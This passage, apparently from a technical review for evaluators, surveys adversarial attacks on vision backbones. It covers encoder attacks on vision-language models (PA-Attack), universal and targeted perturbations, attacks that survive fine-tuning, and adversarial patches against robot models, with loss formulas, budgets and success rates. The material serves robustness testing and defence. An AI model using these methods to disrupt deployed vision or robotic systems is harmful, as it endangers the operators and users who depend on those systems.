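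Attacks on the encoders of vision-language models have since become much stronger at small budgets. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, all of which use a CLIP encoder. The method adds three elements to the basic patch-token attack.

The first addition is a direction to move towards. Mei and colleagues sort the features of 3,000 ordinary photographs into 20 groups and average each group to get a prototype. The attack pushes the image's features away from the original and towards the least similar prototype, so that it changes many properties of the picture and not just one or two. The second addition gives more weight to the patches that the class token attends to most. The third recalculates those weights after 50 rounds, because attention shifts as the image changes, and then runs 100 more. With v for the original tokens, v′ for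 the changed ones, p for the prototype and w for the weights, the attack minimises

L = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ · [ cos(vⱼ, v′ⱼ) − λ · cos(v′ⱼ, pⱼ) ]

The table gives the scores of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. AttackVLM-ii and VEAttack are earlier methods that lower the cosine similarity of the class token and of the patch tokens.

| Attack | Captions | Questions about text in images | General questions | Checking which objects are present |
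|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| AttackVLM-ii (class token) | 41.3 | 19.7 | 55.1 | 69.0 |
| VEAttack (patch tokens) | 10.8 | 13.8 | 42.9 | 47.5 |
| PA-Attack | 6.1 | 8.3 | 33.9 | 29.6 |

Across the three models and five sets of test images, PA-Attack removed an average of 75.1% of the original score at a budget of 4/255 and 72.6% at 2/255. Most of the damage comes from attacking the patch tokens. With 150 rounds and a budget of 4/255, the plain attack removed 94.8% of the caption score, and PA-Attack's additions raised this to 96.5%. The additions mattered more for questions about text, where the reduction rose from 77.9% to 86.3%.

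An evaluator can therefore start with the simple patch-token loss and add the refinements if a question-answering system appears to withstand it. The three models in this comparison date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

### One change for many images

All the attacks described so far compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change applied to every image. Using one means a large test takes less compute to run, but it is harder to find because it has to work on pictures that have little in common.

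L4A, the method of Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, works on the backbone's first layer. Ban and Dong compared weights before and after fine-tuning and found that early layers changed least, so damage there was most likely to survive a developer's training. The attack doesn't measure a distance from the original features. It looks for the change δ that makes the first layer's outputs as large as possible over many images, by minimising

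L(δ) = − average of ‖ f₁(x + δ) ‖²

The inflated outputs then mask the useful ones. An improved version also uses random-noise images with varying brightness and contrast, which keeps the change from becoming too specific to ImageNet.

With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, L4A caused an average error rate of 72.2% on ten classification tasks for a ResNet-101 and 77.8% for a ResNet-50, both pre-trained with a version of SimCLR. For a ViT-B pre-trained as a masked autoencoder, the rate was 95.3%. The ResNet-101's error rate ranged from 11% to 95% across the tasks. These figures overstate the attack's effect because they count images that the system would have got wrong anyway, and because Ban and Dong report the best of four stopping points.

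The basic version of L4A is weak against a classifier for the original ImageNet classes. It fooled the ResNet-101 on 37% of images, while an older universal attack that uses a classification head fooled it on 88%. On the ten new tasks, L4A did better, averaging 67% to the older attack's 44%. Ban and Dong explain this through gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that two different images produce. It was 0.61 for L4A and 0.002 for the older attack. When gradients from different images point in similar directions, a change that works on one set of images is more likely to work on another.

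*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, which trains a small network, the generator, to turn a fixed block of random numbers into a single change that is applied to every image. The training objective has three terms. The first pushes the features of changed images away from those of the originals, and the second keeps the change small. The third makes the fine detail of changed images as different as possible from that of the originals, because Zhou and colleagues expected networks to rely heavily on texture. This term partly replaces the guidance that labels would give.

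Zhou and colleagues attacked 14 kinds of pre-trained ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and averaged the results over four classification tasks and two training sets for the attack's generator. Average success rates ranged from 67% to 83% for backbones pre-trained on ImageNet and from 61% to 88% for those pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The method can also produce a patch covering 3% of the image. The patch averaged above 91% for every ImageNet backbone, but this tests a visible change rather than an imperceptible one.

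In Zhou and colleagues' own comparison on six backbones, AdvEncoder succeeded on 53% to 62% of images and the versions of L4A on 25% to 54%. L4A's higher published figures come from other backbones and a larger perturbation budget, so the two papers don't show which method is better in general. Both are weaker than per-image attacks, which cause near-total failure with smaller average changes, so a universal perturbation is best suited to a quick first check.

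### Steering the system towards a chosen answer

Some wrong answers do more harm than others. If a factory's inspection system labels a sound part as cracked, someone checks it again, but a cracked part labeled as sound may go unnoticed. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce one particular answer, which seems impossible without knowing the system's classes.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, get around this by choosing an image where other targeted attacks choose a label. They call it the threat image. If the backbone gives the changed image exactly the same features as the threat image, every possible head must give both the same answer. Lei and colleagues train a generator G that looks at each image x and produces a change for it, by minimising

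L = 2 · ‖ f(x + G(x)) − f(t) ‖ + ‖ G(x) ‖

where t is the threat image. The first term pulls the features towards the target and the second keeps the change small. After training, producing a change for a new image takes a single pass through the generator, with no search.

They tested ten backbones on three sets of pictures with ten classes each, and counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the changed image the same label as the threat image. They paired each set used to train the generator with each set used for the system's task, which made nine combinations. The average success rate was 61% in the hardest combination and at least 89% in the others. Accuracy usually fell to around 10%, as it must when a ten-class system gives every picture the same label. On a CLIP ViT-B, the success rate was at least 97% in eight combinations and 68% in the ninth. The attack also worked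 on image search.

The choice of threat image mattered only moderately, with nine others giving average success rates from 84% to 100%. Adapting the change to each picture mattered far more, because moving different pictures to the same point in feature space requires a different change for each. When Lei and colleagues used one shared change for all pictures, average success on the three tasks fell from almost 100% to 35%, 76% and 9%.

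Cosine similarity was unreliable here, although Hu and colleagues had found it better than distance for an untargeted attack. With a MoCo v2 backbone, the distance loss succeeded on more than 99% of images and the cosine loss on none. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so features can point in the target's direction and still be far from it. An untargeted attack only has to push features away from where they started, and a change of direction is often enough to do that.

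These percentages are weaker evidence about large systems than they appear. All the backbones except CLIP were small networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. The attacker also controls the system's answer only indirectly, so if the system's classes don't fit the threat image well, the system may give a label the attacker didn't expect.

### How to read a pass or a failure

A system can withstand a feature attack because it alters the image before the backbone receives it. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not survive resizing or flipping, and many products resize every image they receive. But an attack can be designed to allow for such steps. Hu and colleagues found that random resizing during the search for an adversarial image made every attack they compared much more effective. The evaluator should therefore apply the product's own preprocessing in each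 round of the search, or vary the image size each round if the exact preprocessing is unknown.

A large change in the features can also leave the answer unchanged. In the running example, the label depends on the differences between the scores of 20 classes. These differences depend on at most 19 directions in a 384-dimensional space, so the features can move any distance in the remaining 365 without changing the label. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that universal changes may move an image a long way within its own class.

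Pulfer and colleagues' measurements on the ViT-S show that the distance between original and attacked features can be misleading. Attacking the class token lowered its cosine similarity to the original to −0.8 and left 7.5% of images correctly classified. Attacking the patch tokens lowered the class token's similarity only to −0.3 but left 0.1% of images correctly classified. A test should therefore report how often the system's answer changed, since a low cosine similarity doesn't prove anything about the finished system.

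Someone who has only the backbone can run a stronger test than the feature attack by training a substitute head and attacking through it. *Backbone is All You Need* reports that, on detectors of synthetic images, this attack was clearly more successful than one on the output features alone and came close to a white-box attack on the real detector. Failing the feature attack proves that an outsider with the public backbone can break the system, but a developer whose system passes still has to run the white-box attack through the real head.

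## Measuring how much fine-tuning and a secret head protect

A developer who builds on a public backbone can keep the head, the training data and any changes to the backbone's weights private. In the published experiments, keeping the head secret gave little protection, and fine-tuning with LoRA added little more. Full fine-tuning stopped some attacks almost completely but failed against others, so a developer can't rely on it without testing.

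### How a head can ignore an attack

A feature attack doesn't use the head, so it can change features that the head ignores. Suppose a backbone outputs only two numbers, and an inspection system answers "cracked" whenever the first number is positive. A photograph of a cracked part has the features (1, 3), and an attack moves them to (1, −3). The cosine similarity between the two is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8

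The system still answers "cracked" because the first number is still 1, even though the attack has nearly reversed the features as measured by cosine similarity. Moving the features to (−1, 3) would change the answer but give a cosine similarity of +0.8. Minimising cosine similarity therefore favours the harmless change over the harmful one.

In a real backbone, changing the pixels usually disturbs many features at once, so a complete miss like this is unlikely. A miss is more likely when there are fewer classes, because a linear head that chooses between two classes uses a single direction in feature space, while a head for 1,000 classes can use all 384 directions of a ViT-S. A secret head should therefore help most in systems that give yes-or-no answers.

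A secret head helps much less against an attack that copies another image's features, as Lei and colleagues did with their threat images. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues explained that copying can also work when the developer retrains some of the later layers, as long as the attack matches the other image's values at the last frozen layer.

Wang and colleagues also used copying for attacks in which any wrong answer counts as success. They computed a separate change to the image for each of several target images, then kept the changed version whose features came closest to its target's. As few as five target images were enough for a high success rate. But the features can rarely be matched exactly when the change must be small, so the head can still affect the result.

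### What an attacker loses without the head

In ordinary classification, an attack computed without a classification head can work about as well as one computed with it. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, then computed adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the others. One attack used the source network's head. The other replaced the head's scores with the distances between an image's features and the average features of each class. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the target networks kept 11.0% accuracy against the attack with the head and 10.6% against the one without. At 4/255, the figures were 35.2% and 37.6%.

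The headless attack still used labelled images from the target's task, so this experiment measures only the protection from keeping the head secret. In another experiment, Abdelkader and colleagues also withheld the task from the attacker. The target was a frozen ImageNet backbone with a new head for CIFAR-10. The attack used only the public ImageNet model and raised the target's error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%.

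Random noise of the same strength raised the error rate to 44.4%, about half the increase the attack caused. The pictures were CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels, which may be why noise did so much damage. Random noise is an easy control to run, and a tester who omits it may blame the attack for damage that any disturbance would cause.

The best evidence on yes-or-no systems comes from *Backbone is All You Need*, which tested detectors of synthetic images, each with a frozen backbone and a small private head. The researchers compared a plain feature attack with attacks through a stand-in head that they trained on real and synthetic images. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each attack changed the detector's answer. Swin is a transformer trained with labels.

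| Attack, all at 8/255 | CLIP (%) | Swin (%) | DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 50 | 51 | 28 |
| Through one self-trained layer | 83 | 84 | 49 |
| Through the full stand-in head | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| White-box, through the real head | 100 | 100 | 62 |

On all three backbones, the plain feature attack was about half as successful as the white-box attack. Training a stand-in head removed nearly all of that difference.

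An attack success rate of 50% means the detector does no better than guessing, since a guess between two answers is wrong half the time. The researchers also measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic image a higher "synthetic" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The feature attack lowered the CLIP detector's AUC from 0.88 to 0.54 and the Swin detector's from 0.79 to 0.47, because it erased the information the detectors needed without steering them towards a particular answer. The attack using a stand-in head lowered both AUCs to 0.00, so the detectors consistently scored real images as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic ones. The secret head halved the success rate of the plain attack, but the detector was still useless on the attacked images.

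In these tests, the stand-in head's training data and augmentation (the random changes made to images during training) were the same as the detector's. The researchers then took some of this knowledge away for the CLIP detector:

| What the attacker lacked or got wrong | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the head's weights | 100 |
| Number of layers in the head | 98–99 |
| All but 200 of the training images | 98.5 |
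| Augmentation | 98.5 |
| Training images | 85 |
| Training images and augmentation | 70 |

Hiding the head's design gave the system almost no protection, but hiding the training data gave it some. Developers testing their own system should train the stand-in head on the system's real training data, because a different dataset would make the system look safer than it is.

### Whether DINOv2 resisted the attack

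A secret head can't explain the low figures for DINOv2, since the white-box attack had access to the real head and still succeeded on only 62% of images. *Backbone is All You Need* attributes the result to DINOv2's pre-training on both whole images and patches, and to its register tokens, which are extra tokens that reduce unusually large values inside the network. According to the paper, these probably make the loss change more smoothly, which leaves fewer sharp gradients to exploit. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

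A weak attack seems at least as likely. The attack ran for only 14 steps, and the paper doesn't give the step size. If each step changed a colour value by a tenth of a level, 14 steps could move it at most 1.4 levels from its starting point, although the budget allowed eight. Other attacks on undefended DINOv2 models did far more damage with smaller changes. Çağatan and colleagues needed only 20 steps and a budget of 1/255 to bring two of the smaller models below 1% accuracy on ImageNet. Pulfer and colleagues reduced the running example to 0.0% on PascalVOC.

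The comparison isn't exact, because a classifier with 1,000 classes can be wrong in many more ways than a detector with two. The same 14 steps were also enough to defeat CLIP and Swin completely, so DINOv2 may be harder to attack in a few steps. But an attacker can run more steps. Repeating the white-box attack with several hundred steps, different step sizes and several random starting points would settle the question. If the success rate keeps rising, the original attack was too weak. Until someone does this, 62% is only a lower bound on the damage a white-box attacker can do to the DINOv2 detector.

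### Which secrets matter most

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of partial knowledge, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They took 21 public backbones and trained each on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of flowers and photographs of pets. They trained only the head in half of the models and all the weights in the other half. The head had either one layer or three. This gives 16 versions of each backbone, or 336 models. The study's total is 352, and the other 16 probably come from a separate experiment on one backbone.

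The researchers attacked each model in turn with adversarial examples computed on the other models built from the same backbone. These other models represented an attacker's guesses at the target, which varied in accuracy. The researchers count about 20,000 comparisons. With 16 versions of each of 21 backbones, there are only 5,040 pairs of different source and target models, so the total presumably includes several attacks per pair.

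The transfer rate fell furthest below the white-box success rate when one model was fully fine-tuned and the other had only a new head trained on a frozen backbone. A difference in dataset mattered less, and a difference in head depth mattered least. The attacks came close to white-box success against targets with a frozen backbone but were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, where knowing more about the target hardly helped.

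This ranking combines what the attacker knows with what the developer did. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate whether or not the attacker had guessed it, so the training itself seems to matter more than keeping it secret. In another analysis that supports this, Arakelyan and colleagues measured how uncertain the targets were about the attacked images and calculated how strongly each factor affected that uncertainty. The F-statistic, which is larger for stronger effects, was 1,239 for the target's training mode and 0.5 for the source's, which is no more than chance would produce. For the dataset, it was 1,184 for the target and 5 for the source. These differences are very large, although they concern uncertainty rather than wrong answers.

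In the larger study, a plain feature attack on the public backbone worked better than almost all the attacks through a guessed model. Against the synthetic-image detectors, however, a stand-in head made the attack much stronger, probably because the stand-in heads were trained on the detectors' own task. In the larger study, 12 of the 15 possible source models for each target were trained on a different dataset, and a head trained to tell cats from dogs may direct the attack at features that don't matter for flowers. A tester should therefore train a stand-in head if the task is known and attack the features directly if it isn't.

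The absolute success rates in this study are less reliable than the ranking because they count every wrong answer, including those on images that the target misclassified before the attack. For the five backbones pre-trained by colourisation, the average rates were 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would produce almost the same error rates, so either the attack reduced the models to chance or they were poor from the start. Three of these backbones, with two different designs, also have the same rate of 24.91% on flowers, which would be unlikely if the attack alone determined the result.

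Twelve of the 21 backbones were trained on colourisation, jigsaw or rotation tasks, and none is as recent as DINOv2. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of knowledge help an attacker than about how often an attack would succeed on a current system.

### Knowing the weights or knowing everything else

Arakelyan and colleagues also compared an attacker who has only the backbone's weights with one who knows everything except the target's weights. They trained two sets of models from one SwAV ResNet-50. The sets matched in dataset, training mode and head depth but used different batch sizes, so each target had a closely matched model with different weights. One attack used the matched model, and the other used only the original SwAV backbone. On average, the backbone-only attack was at least as successful, though the difference was small for flowers and pets.

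They conclude that having the backbone's weights is equivalent to having all the other information about a target. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the developer's data and training recipe added little for an attacker who already had the backbone. The twins also started from the public SwAV weights, so in effect both attackers had the backbone, and one also had the data and recipe. The experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with the recipe but without the backbone.

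Hiding the training recipe gives a developer limited security. A secret dataset makes an attacker's stand-in head less accurate, but the attacker can still use the plain feature attack, which needs no dataset.

### Whether the backbone is worth more than queries

The study also reports that attacks using the backbone beat a strong black-box attack called Square, but the comparison favors the backbone attacks because Square was allowed far fewer queries than usual. Square tries random changes to an image and uses the target's responses to decide which to keep. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed it ten queries per image, although their own review of earlier work gives the usual number as 1,000 to 100,000.

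The study allowed only ten queries, partly to imitate real-world constraints, and a service that blocks repeated, nearly identical images might impose a limit as strict. The results show that having the public backbone helps an attacker more than ten queries do. The study doesn't show whether an attack with thousands of queries would do better or worse than the backbone attack. The backbone attack does have the advantage of needing no queries, so the operator has no sequence of suspicious images to notice before the final one arrives.

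### What LoRA and full fine-tuning change

Pulfer and colleagues adapted three ViT-B backbones to ImageNet, using either rank-8 LoRA or full fine-tuning, and attacked the adapted models with adversarial examples computed on the original public models. The table shows accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes, where the attacks changed pixel values by an average of about 2.5 levels out of 255. MSN, the masked Siamese network, learns to give a partly hidden image the same features as the complete one.

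| Backbone | Attack | Frozen (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features only | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | Features only | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Features only | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Through the original model's head | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Through the original model's head | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Through the original model's head | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

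On clean images, the frozen systems had accuracies of 90.5% for DINOv2, 71.5% for MAE and 85.8% for MSN. LoRA therefore left all three systems almost as vulnerable as before. Full fine-tuning preserved most of the accuracy under attack, and the fine-tuned DINOv2 was slightly more accurate under attack than the frozen version was on clean images. Pulfer and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the fine-tuned models, so the exact drop in accuracy is unknown, but for DINOv2 it is at most 8 percentage points under either attack.

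The lower half of the table shows another test of a stand-in head, which was trained on the unmodified backbone and used in place of the target's own head. This attack did more damage than the feature attack in all six comparisons with fine-tuned models. With MAE and MSN, the gap was about nine or ten points even after full fine-tuning.

Other researchers found much less protection. *Renofeation* (2020) reports that an attack designed for models in which only the last layer had been retrained also fooled models fine-tuned end to end. Models trained from random weights were much more robust to it, although often much less accurate. By 2026, Lei and colleagues were treating persistence after fine-tuning as a defining property of this kind of attack.

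*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest results. The study covered three ViT-B backbones, DINO, MAE and AugReg (which is trained with labels), each fine-tuned on ten datasets. The attack used only the public backbone to compute a separate change for each image, within a budget of 10/255. It caused average error rates of 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% after LoRA and 95.3% after AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers.

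These error rates include ordinary mistakes, but Zheng and colleagues also list every model's accuracy on clean images. Averaging their figures gives the actual damage:

| Method of adaptation | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 | 6.9 |
| LoRA | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| AdaptFormer | 83.9 | 4.7 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by about two percentage points on average, but it helped far more in a few cases. On reading house numbers, a fully fine-tuned DINO kept 62.9% accuracy, compared with 22.0% after LoRA and 9.7% after AdaptFormer. On photographs of cars, the same backbone kept no more than 3% with any of the three methods.

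The attack also worked on systems fine-tuned from MAE for other tasks, reducing a segmentation score from 48.1 to 15.5 and an object-detection score from 51.5 to 35.6. The detector may be more vulnerable than this drop suggests, because the attack altered only one region of each image.

Even a universal perturbation can survive fine-tuning. Ban and Dong reported average error rates of 72% to 95% for their first-layer attack, all on fine-tuned models.

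### Why studies disagree about full fine-tuning

The accuracy left after full fine-tuning ranges from 92% in one study to less than 7% in another, but the attacks were very different:

| Study | Layer attacked | Largest change allowed | Data for fine-tuning | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues, features only | Last | 8/255, with an average of about 2.6/255 | ImageNet | 84–92 |
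| Zheng and colleagues | First, or the most vulnerable later layers | 10/255 | Ten smaller datasets | 7 |
| Ban and Dong | First | About 13/255, the same change for every image | Ten smaller datasets | 5–28 |

Ordinary mistakes explain little of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues report an average error rate of 93% after full fine-tuning, and ordinary mistakes account for about 14 of those 93 percentage points.

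The choice of layer probably explains much more. Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changes the later layers most, so an attack on the last layer targets the part of the public model that differs most from its fine-tuned version.

The most vulnerable layers differ between backbones. Zheng and colleagues found them in the first three layers of MAE, layers 7 to 9 of DINO and the last two layers of AugReg. Their method starts with the first layer and, if the features there don't move far enough, looks for the four most vulnerable layers in the rest of the network. When they ran the first-layer universal attack on the same fully fine-tuned models, the error rate was 94.7% for those built from MAE but only 23.0% for those built from DINO, which had an error rate of 11.7% without any attack. A researcher who tried only that attack on DINO would have concluded that full fine-tuning protected the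 model well.

The size of the change matters too, and a budget of 10/255 permits an average change up to four times as large as the one in the study where full fine-tuning worked. The search method can also make a large difference. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked MSN using examples computed on a different backbone, a better search method reduced its accuracy from 75.1% to 17.9% with the same average change. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning experiment with that method, so the 92.4% for DINOv2 comes from one fairly gentle attack.

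The effect of the amount of fine-tuning is harder to judge. Long training on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images could move the weights further from the public file than training on a small dataset would. But more training doesn't always help. Ban and Dong tracked one model during fine-tuning on STL-10, a dataset of everyday objects. After five passes through the data, it had 95.4% accuracy on clean images and 55.0% under their attack. By the 19th pass, clean accuracy had risen to 97.0%, but accuracy under attack had dropped to 29.0%. Most developers stop training when clean accuracy peaks, so they may miss the most robust version.

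None of these studies varied the layer, the budget and the fine-tuning data separately on the same model, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. The layer and the budget are the most likely main causes, because both affect whether an attack can use the parts of the public backbone that fine-tuning leaves nearly intact.

A developer who has fully fine-tuned a backbone should use the public weights to attack the finished system through the first layer, the middle layers, the last layer and a stand-in head. Each attack should run at the largest budget the developer considers realistic. If they all fail, that is reasonable evidence of protection against someone who has only the public weights, but not against someone who obtains the fine-tuned weights through a leak or by extracting them from a product that runs on customers' devices.

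## Testing when the attacker does not know the backbone

An attacker who can't identify a system's backbone has to compute adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer. Published results vary widely on how often this works. Attacks transferred inconsistently between public backbones when researchers used small image changes and a basic search, but they did serious damage when researchers allowed larger changes and designed the search for transfer.

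### Why one change can fool two networks

Two networks trained to do the same job may draw similar boundaries between classes. If they compute exactly the same function, any image that fools one also fools the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses this extreme case to distinguish changes to an image from changes made directly to a network's internal features. Suppose a second network has the same features as the first, but rotated, and a head that undoes the rotation. Both networks give the same answer for every image, but a change designed for the first network's features points in the wrong direction when added to the second's. Its effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. For random directions in a 384-dimensional space, that cosine is typically about 0.05, so about a twentieth of the effect would remain.

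The paper found the same split in image classifiers, where noise transferred if it was optimised on the input but not if it was optimised on the internal representations. A feature attack on a backbone can therefore transfer, because it alters pixels even though it measures its effect on features.

Real networks don't compute identical functions, so an attack that transfers between them must rely on some other similarity, which may come from shared training data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that store more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. An attack can exploit this overlap by disturbing several features whose side effects add up. It works on a second network only if the features there overlap in a similar way.

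The paper tested this by varying how the features were correlated in the training data. When correlations linked all the features, 98% of attacks transferred between networks, compared with 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. Correlations in the data seem to lead separately trained networks to the same arrangement. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a controlled setting and doesn't show how much of the transfer between public backbones the mechanism explains.

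Networks may also rely on the same useful but fragile features. For example, a fine texture might be more common on cats than on dogs. Learning that texture makes a network somewhat more accurate, but a small change to the pixels can erase or imitate it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples computed on adversarially trained networks transfer strongly, and attributes this to meaningful visual features that many models share. This is better evidence that the features are shared than that they are fragile, because adversarial training teaches a network to avoid fragile features. The paper also reports strong transfer between some ordinary networks of closely related design, such as ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base.

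Adversarial examples don't necessarily transfer between models that share an architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD examples computed on the ordinary network fooled that network every time but fooled the adversarially trained one on only 0.4% of images. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. The paper also mapped which pixels each classifier was sensitive to. The maps of ordinary classifiers barely agreed, and attacks rarely transferred between these classifiers. Robust classifiers had more similar maps, and attacks transferred better between them.

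These explanations overlap, since shared data and shared features might both give two networks similar decision boundaries. Evaluators cannot yet use any of them to predict whether an attack will transfer between a particular pair of backbones.

### Transfer between 18 public backbones

Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on each of 18 public backbones and tested them on all the others. The backbones came from seven pre-training families and had between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Each had a linear classification head and a segmentation head. The researchers kept the average pixel change at about 2.5 levels out of 255 and averaged the damage over the two tasks.

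Transfer was moderate and inconsistent for both feature attacks and attacks through a task head. It was more likely between models of different sizes from the same family, but it often failed even there. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern to explain why.

Shared training data can't be the whole explanation. Fourteen of the backbones were trained on ImageNet, and the four DINOv2 models were trained on a larger collection that includes it. A shared training objective doesn't explain the results well either. DINO and MSN have similar objectives, but iBOT, whose objective includes DINO's loss, didn't stand out in the same way.

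The test probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because it used a basic search, and the better search that Pulfer and colleagues tried on MSN did far more damage. Their cross-model results are evidence that attacks don't always transfer between models, but a developer can't conclude from them that an undisclosed backbone is safe.

### Making a familiar image look unfamiliar

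Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, reported much stronger transfer, including from CLIP to DINOv2. They targeted systems with an out-of-distribution detector, a component that rejects images unlike those the system is meant to handle. A system for recognising pet breeds, for example, should reject a photograph of a forest. Their attack makes a pet photograph look unfamiliar, so the system rejects it.

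The feature attack was based on cosine similarity without centring. The search also used random resizing and momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. It ran for 20 rounds with a budget of 16/255. The detector's threshold was the confidence score that 95% of unaltered pet photographs exceed.

| Source of the attack | DINOv2 ViT-L: accuracy (%) | DINOv2 ViT-L: rejected (%) | SWAG ViT-L: accuracy (%) | SWAG ViT-L: rejected (%) |
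|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1 | 79.2 | 11.0 | 91.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 3.2 | 92.7 | 14.7 | 75.9 |
| SWAG ViT-B | 70.3 | 45.9 | 10.6 | 83.9 |

SWAG is a backbone trained with weak labels. Both targets in the table had a linear head.

How well attacks transferred between two models depended strongly on the direction. An attack computed on DINOv2 left SWAG with 14.7% accuracy, but one computed on SWAG left DINOv2 with 70.3%. The most effective attacks on DINOv2, by far, were computed on a model from the same family. Attacks on SWAG computed on the two CLIP models were about as effective as those computed on a smaller SWAG model.

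The attacker's aim also affects what counts as success. The CLIP-based attack left 38.1% of images correctly labelled on DINOv2, but the detector rejected 79.2%, so at least 17% of images were rejected despite being labelled correctly. A test that counted only wrong labels would have missed those failures. Switching the head to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same DINOv2 model left accuracy similar, at 41.0%, but lowered the rejection rate to 47.8%.

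These results are compatible with those of Pulfer and colleagues. A budget of 16/255 allows an average change up to six times as large as theirs, and the CLIP attack used two source models and a search designed for transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues found that an attack needed about half the budget to do the same damage against one of its own source models. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage.

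### Patches that disrupt robots

An attacker who can place an object in front of a camera doesn't have to keep the change to the image invisible. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one square patch designed to disrupt several robot models. The patch covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, about 5% of the area, and its pixels can take any value.

The patch was computed on OpenVLA, whose visual features come from DINOv2 and SigLIP. The main part of the loss pushed the features of the patched image away from those of the original. Another part drew the model's attention to the patch, and a third made the image's features mismatch the instruction. During training, the patch appeared at random positions and angles. An inner loop also made tiny changes to each image to counteract the patch, so that the search would find a pattern that worked despite them.

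The case for transfer rests on a linear map A from the source model's features to the target's. If Δz is the change the patch causes in the source's features and Δg the change in the target's, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − e

where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector and e limits the error of the linear map. A large change in the source therefore guarantees a change in the target if σ is large and e is small. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features and that the most strongly matched directions agreed almost perfectly. But the guarantee depends on the worst-matched direction, so these measurements make transfer plausible without establishing it.

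The researchers tested the patch in LIBERO, a robot simulator, with 100 runs in each of four groups of tasks. They made one version of the patch from simulated footage and another from footage of real robots. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Target model | No patch | Patch from simulated footage | Patch from real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w, trained on all four groups | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
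| OpenVLA-oft, trained on each group separately | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

The first two targets are further-trained versions of OpenVLA. The results on them are good evidence that a patch can survive fine-tuning, but attacking them is closer to attacking a known backbone than an unknown one. π0 has a different design, backbone and training history, and the patch lowered its success rate by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points.

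Even that drop may overstate how well the optimised pattern transfers. In a separate test on OpenVLA, a patch of random noise reduced the success rate by 4.8 points, from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the optimised patches reduced it to less than 3%. Lu and colleagues don't report a random-patch result for π0, so part of the drop there could come from covering 5% of the image rather than from the optimised pattern.

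Patch size had a large effect on OpenVLA-oft. The success rate was 79.75% when the patch from real footage covered 3% of the image and 20.75% when it covered 10%.

All the percentages come from the simulator, including those for the patch made from real footage. In the physical test of three tasks, repeated three times, the patch made every run fail. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but the test was too small to give a reliable failure rate and had no random patch for comparison.

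### How the test protocol changes the result

A transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test protocol. Researchers commonly let an attack change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues varied both the limit and the definition of success, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and three other ordinary classifiers as targets. They tested 500 images that every model had labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives the average percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

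| Attack | Any wrong answer, 16/255 | Any wrong answer, 4/255 | One chosen answer, 16/255 | One chosen answer, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
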